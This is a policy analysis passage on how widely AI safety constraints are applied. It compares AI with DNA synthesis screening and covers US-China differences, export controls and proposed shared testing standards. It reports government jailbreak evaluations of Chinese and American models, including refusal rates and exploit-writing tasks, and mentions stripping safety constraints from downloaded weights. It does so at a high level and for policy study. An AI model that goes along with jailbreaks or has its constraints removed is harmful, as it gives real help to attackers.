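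The capability threshold also differs by harm and by user. A modest model can write a convincing scam message, so thousands of models are already above the threshold for fraud. A beginner trying to make a pandemic virus needs help with almost everything, so the threshold is much higher than for a virologist stuck on one step. Testers who set the threshold with only beginners in mind would leave out some models that could help an expert.

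### What DNA suppliers show about coverage

Companies that make synthetic DNA have a similar problem, because a customer can try another supplier if one refuses. *Screening State of Play* describes the usual safeguards, drawing on 18 interviews with suppliers and others. A supplier checks who the customer is and whether they belong to a trusted organisation, and a program compares the order with known dangerous sequences. Staff review any match and ask the customer to explain it before accepting or cancelling the order.

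In the United States, screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to suppliers in the early 2000s who feared both misuse and badly designed laws. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a faster, cheaper screen with no human review. Critics said it would be less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November, five companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a common procedure for screening orders and customers. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reports that by 2017 the consortium's members were voluntarily screening orders longer than 200 base pairs, the paired units of DNA.

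Consortium membership was a poor measure of coverage. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested 38 suppliers by ordering DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus and the poison ricin. The DNA was in a form that was legal to sell, and law enforcement knew about the test. Thirty-six suppliers shipped it, and only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the consortium, according to Epstein and colleagues.

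Several consortium members told the team that they had screened the orders and recognised the sequences, but shipped them because each order was legal and harmless on its own. These companies followed the rule, but it was too narrow. The same could easily happen with AI if every developer adopted a baseline constraint that left out some of the ways a model can help someone cause harm.

Suppliers also said they couldn't demand authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors. Edison and colleagues later retested eight American companies outside the consortium, several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to them, and all eight shipped again.

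Legal duties seem to work better. In 2024 suppliers learned that French law covered some DNA of this kind and imposed criminal liability. Edison and colleagues report that more suppliers serving French researchers then adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier turned down free ones. They call the increase marked but give no figures, so how much coverage rose is unclear.

The United States now has a DNA screening rule with penalties, though it covers only part of the market. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using software that the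 standards institute NIST has verified. A grant holder who breaks the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years.

A terrorist is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the rule will stop one only if certified suppliers also screen customers without federal funding, which nothing requires them to do. A supplier with no federally funded customers can ignore the rule. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. The House bill, introduced on 31 August, has not moved past committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). That June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers had called for mandatory screening in a letter (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

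The surprise test is the most useful of several things AI regulators could copy from this history. A government could send hosts disguised requests to check whether they run guard models, then publish the results, which would be more useful than a list of companies that had signed a pledge. It could also require its own agencies and grant holders to buy AI services only from hosts that passed. As with DNA, this requirement would miss the worst customers unless hosts used the same safeguards for everybody.

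Foreign suppliers are hard to cover in both DNA synthesis and AI. Edison and colleagues didn't test Chinese DNA suppliers, which they say have an estimated 40 per cent of the world market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules on market access to encourage screening abroad, because suppliers want American customers. Such rules would also put pressure on foreign AI companies that sell access to their models in the United States, but much less on those that give their weights away.

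The biggest difference is that an attacker must order DNA from a supplier each time, so the danger would fall as soon as every supplier began screening orders carefully. Someone who has downloaded a capable model can keep using it without anyone's permission, so improving coverage later doesn't constrain copies that were downloaded without safeguards.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are a closer analogy to open-weight models. The November policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A manufacturer can build that check into a machine it designs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control.

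### How much coverage each harm needs

Any level of coverage helps against fraud, because every popular service that blocks scams prevents some of them. The best places to enforce constraints are the hosts and apps with the most users. But professional gangs are likely to switch to models without constraints, and the models they need are small, old and impossible to recall. Raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent would probably prevent less fraud than banks could by delaying suspicious transfers and calling customers back to confirm them.

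Covering a larger share of use should do more to prevent sexual images that people make on impulse, since few of these offenders will look for a model hub if an app refuses. It will hardly affect committed groups that trade images of child abuse, because they already have their own models, and police will still have to find them.

Cyberattacks fall between fraud and biological weapons in how much coverage they require. Criminals who attack thousands of small targets behave much like fraudsters, so partial coverage would reduce their attacks. A skilled group that wants to break into one hospital needs only one capable model that isn't covered. But the group also needs security holes that are still open, so a given model becomes less dangerous as defenders patch them. Keeping the best models covered for the few months that patching takes could prevent a lot of damage, even if a copy with its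 safety constraints removed appeared afterwards.

For pandemic weapons, the constraint has to hold in every model above the danger level, including every altered copy, as long as defences remain weak. Constraining the models that account for nearly all use is not enough. Full coverage is easiest to achieve while only a few developers can build such a model and none has published one. Even a few developers may not all comply, so governments also need DNA screening that covers every supplier.

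## Will developers in different countries accept the same baseline?

A baseline against pandemic weapons fails if one capable developer ignores it, so it needs the consent of companies that answer to rival governments. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. No American or European law can stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights.

### How far developers differ now

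The best-known comparison dates from September 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, sent openly malicious requests to DeepSeek's and American models, using a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

A later test found a Chinese model that was harder to jailbreak. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with that jailbreak, which also often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. Ten tasks is a small sample, but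 a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would refuse none of ten only about 6 per cent of the time.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

The comparison favours the American models in one respect. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models through their developers' services, with the filters switched on. This realistically reflects what each user gets, but it also means that some of the gap comes from the difference between closed and open-weight models and has little to do with nationality. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, run without filters, would have been a useful addition.

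CAISI also has an interest in the result. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI says its official tasks include working to ensure American dominance of international standards, and most of its recent evaluations listed on the website of its parent body, NIST, are of Chinese models. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone can repeat them by downloading the same weights. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less at stake, took part in the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, and that model didn't refuse to write exploits either.

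### What developers have promised

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives developers that sign it a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

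| Developer | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Signed the EU code by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| Z.ai | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No |

The companies that signed in Seoul have kept their promises unevenly. Özcan and colleagues found that by July 2025 Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta had published a proper framework but then released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against that framework. The framework didn't require Meta to publish one. Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI came out in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline.

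Chinese developers have made similar promises at home. In December 2024, a group that included DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association, including a promise to have teams attack their models before release. So developers on both sides are willing to sign general statements. But no common standard exists, as Özcan and colleagues explain, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

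### What Chinese rules cover

China regulates generative AI more heavily than the United States does, but its main rules apply to services. The Interim Measures of 2023 cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

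Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to both open and closed models. That is right in the sense that a company can't exempt its chatbot by publishing the weights. But the measures don't clearly cover uploading weights to a hub, and they don't bind a company in Germany that downloads the weights and runs them there.

The tests behind registration follow a 2024 technical standard, which lists 31 risks and requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The limit on refusing questions the model ought to answer is a good idea that few Western proposals include. The safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's R1 described earlier would have had trouble meeting a similar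 limit.

However, most of the 31 risks belong in a content policy, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The standard also doesn't cover how a model behaves after someone has tampered with it.

Labelling rules in force since September 2025 work in a similar way. Services must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, and platforms that spread it must check for the labels. Someone abroad who runs a downloaded model can leave the labels off.

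The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee revised in September 2025, is the closest document to a baseline for open weights. It warns that models could make it easier to get knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also says that open-source release can pass a base model's flaws on to everything built on it and help criminals train malicious versions. But the framework is guidance, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

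Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would have to add very little to its existing rules to control a dangerous model. This seems true for a chatbot in China, but the rules lacked a part needed to control published weights until October 2026.

### The October draft on exports

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), running a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, but selling access to it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. The proposal would therefore restrict the export of model weights but not of closed services.

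*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the thresholds for large models, as explained by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold, though the two governments have different reasons for it. Kimi K3 probably used less than a tenth of that compute, but its 2.8 trillion parameters would put it well over the second threshold.

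The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what the government calls "core data", and restrict the export of models of any size trained on "important data". EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that two entries on cyberattacks would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. Their effect depends largely on whether officials apply them to general-purpose models. If the ban covers every model that can build exploits, including GLM-5.3, China would have a stricter rule on publishing such weights than the United States has, but a ban that covers only specialised tools would change very little.

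The exemptions are generous. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says that the controls don't cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. For new releases, China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) says that eligible open-source exports would get automatic licences. Both newspapers are state media. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports, and they must do so until the revised list takes effect. Stan reports that, according to the CCTV-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration and may publish their models openly.

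Beijing could require a safety test at registration, before a model is published. The criteria published so far concern data, sensitive uses, computing power and China's technological lead. A developer whose model gave a beginner real help with a pathogen could apparently satisfy all of them.

### Whether the best Chinese weights will stay public

A common baseline for open weights matters less if the most capable developers stop releasing their weights. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, interprets the October draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. Chinese officials had been discussing the question for months. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. The Wire China's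 *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that nine days later President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people have been predicting that China would close its models, but Chinese developers have kept releasing them openly, as Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Two months before the draft appeared, Cheung and Wang (2026) predicted a compromise in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. They expected that developers would freely publish models with basic capabilities, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. The draft fits this prediction well.

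Companies have their own reasons to withhold or delay publishing model weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an observation from April that some Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their newest weights private because they couldn't afford to give away models that cost so much to train. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, after saying that the model's cyber abilities had advanced faster than the company expected. Two weeks gives defenders hardly any time, but the delay shows that a developer can launch a model before publishing its weights.

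China will most likely keep publishing small and medium-sized models but release its best ones later or not at all. This would remove some of the most dangerous downloadable models without any international agreement. But it wouldn't create a baseline, because Beijing could withhold a safe model for commercial reasons and approve a dangerous one that met the export criteria. American companies could also fill the gap with their own models, as the signatories of the July letter want.

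### Reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect

Biological weapons are the best subject for an agreement. A pandemic that starts in one country reaches the others, and no government gains anything from a model that helps a lone attacker start one. The constraint also costs developers little money. Filtering the training data is inexpensive, and a developer that dropped the constraint would win very little business from one that kept it, because hardly any paying customer chooses a model for its help with dangerous viruses.

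Limits on cyberattack capabilities are much harder to agree on because those capabilities are also useful and help sell models. Moonshot's figures on how often safeguards interrupt American models give customers a reason to buy Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry says its draft is partly meant to prevent AI-written malware from threatening critical infrastructure, a fear the American government shares. But both governments also have agencies that want the capabilities for themselves.

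Competition for market share gives Chinese developers a reason to avoid anything that would slow releases. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models bring more adoption. By March, people had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds that open releases are also meant to win prestige and influence abroad and to undercut American laboratories on price. Cheung and Wang give a more defensive reason: China is short of computing power, and open models give its chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for.

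Each side also suspects the other's motives. An article in Lawfare repeats the House committees' concern about dependence and extends it to poorer countries, where Chinese companies once used subsidised equipment to enter the networks. In Global Times, the trade professor Cui Fan complains that certain countries restrict Chinese research while forcing technology transfers. After the disputes over distillation and banned chips, a Chinese developer might reasonably suspect that an American safety test was meant to hold it back.

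The US and Chinese governments also disagree about what counts as harm. CAISI's evaluation lists censorship among the shortcomings of DeepSeek's models, but China requires some of that censorship for registration. No wording will reconcile these positions, so a common baseline would have to leave out politics and cover a few harms that both governments already treat as crimes.

### What governments agreed in 2026

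In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, AsiaOne reports. President Xi visited Washington on 24 September for a summit with President Trump. The two countries had previously agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

An incident channel could limit the spread of dangerous open weights. If American testers found that a newly published Chinese model gave real help with a pathogen, they could tell Beijing the same day, and Chinese officials could order the developer to withdraw the file before most people had downloaded it. But the channel would be used only after something had gone wrong, and there is no sign so far that either side has agreed to test models or withhold weights.

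Wider agreements have been vague. The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit had 64 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain. Özcan and colleagues point out that it endorsed open-source AI without distinguishing advanced models from the rest.

Britain wants to try again during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a meeting of allies. The part about independent checks could become a baseline for open-weight models if the final text specifies who does the checks and whether they tamper with the model before testing it. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can weaken that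 part.

### Treaty, market access or technical standard

A treaty would carry the most authority, since each government would promise the others to control the developers on its territory, but the precedent in biology is discouraging. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

Open weights are easier to check than a laboratory, because any treaty signatory can download another country's model and test it. Signatories could therefore get very good evidence of a violation, but only after the dangerous model was public. Evidence before release would have to come from the developer's own government, and other signatories would have to trust it or send their own testers. Few companies would willingly show unreleased weights to a rival power. Negotiations would also probably take years, while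 open-weight models trail closed ones by only months.

Governments can put conditions on market access much sooner and without each other's consent. The EU already does this for the largest models. A regulator would see the developer's test results, could run its own tests, and could inspect the records of hosts that serve the model. These conditions give regulators little power over a developer that only gives weights away, and Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could enforce a ban on open-weight models at all.

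Market access also works as an incentive only if developers can earn it by behaving well. The order to remove DeepSeek from American civilian agencies applies however safe DeepSeek's models become, so it gives the company no reason to add safeguards. If the US government wants Chinese developers to keep to a baseline, it will have to give those that pass some market access that it denies the others, which may be the hardest part politically.

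A technical standard isn't binding, so it is the easiest of the three to agree on. It would define the dangerous ability, specify how much time and money testers may spend on tampering, and set a pass mark. The evidence would be a score tied to the hash of a particular file, so another laboratory could check it. Some preparation is under way. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model increases what a person can do. An international network of government testing institutes has also published its key practices, though China wasn't one of its founding members.

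Secrecy is the main obstacle to a standard for biology. CAISI keeps its biological questions private because an attacker could learn what to ask from a good set. To get around this, American and Chinese testers could each write their own questions, test the same 20 published models before and after tampering, and exchange only the scores. If both teams ranked the models in nearly the same order, each would have grounds to trust the other's results without seeing its questions. If the rankings differed, they would at least know that they weren't measuring the same thing.

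Governments could then enforce such a standard separately. China could require a pass for export registration, the EU could write the standard into its code of practice, and if Congress creates an American regulator, that regulator could use it too. A developer would use one test result in all three markets, which is cheaper than taking three different tests and harder to dismiss as a foreign plot. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would probably accept this for biological weapons if Beijing asked them to. Nothing yet suggests that Beijing will ask. The first indication will be whether the final version of the October list mentions what a model can do with a pathogen.
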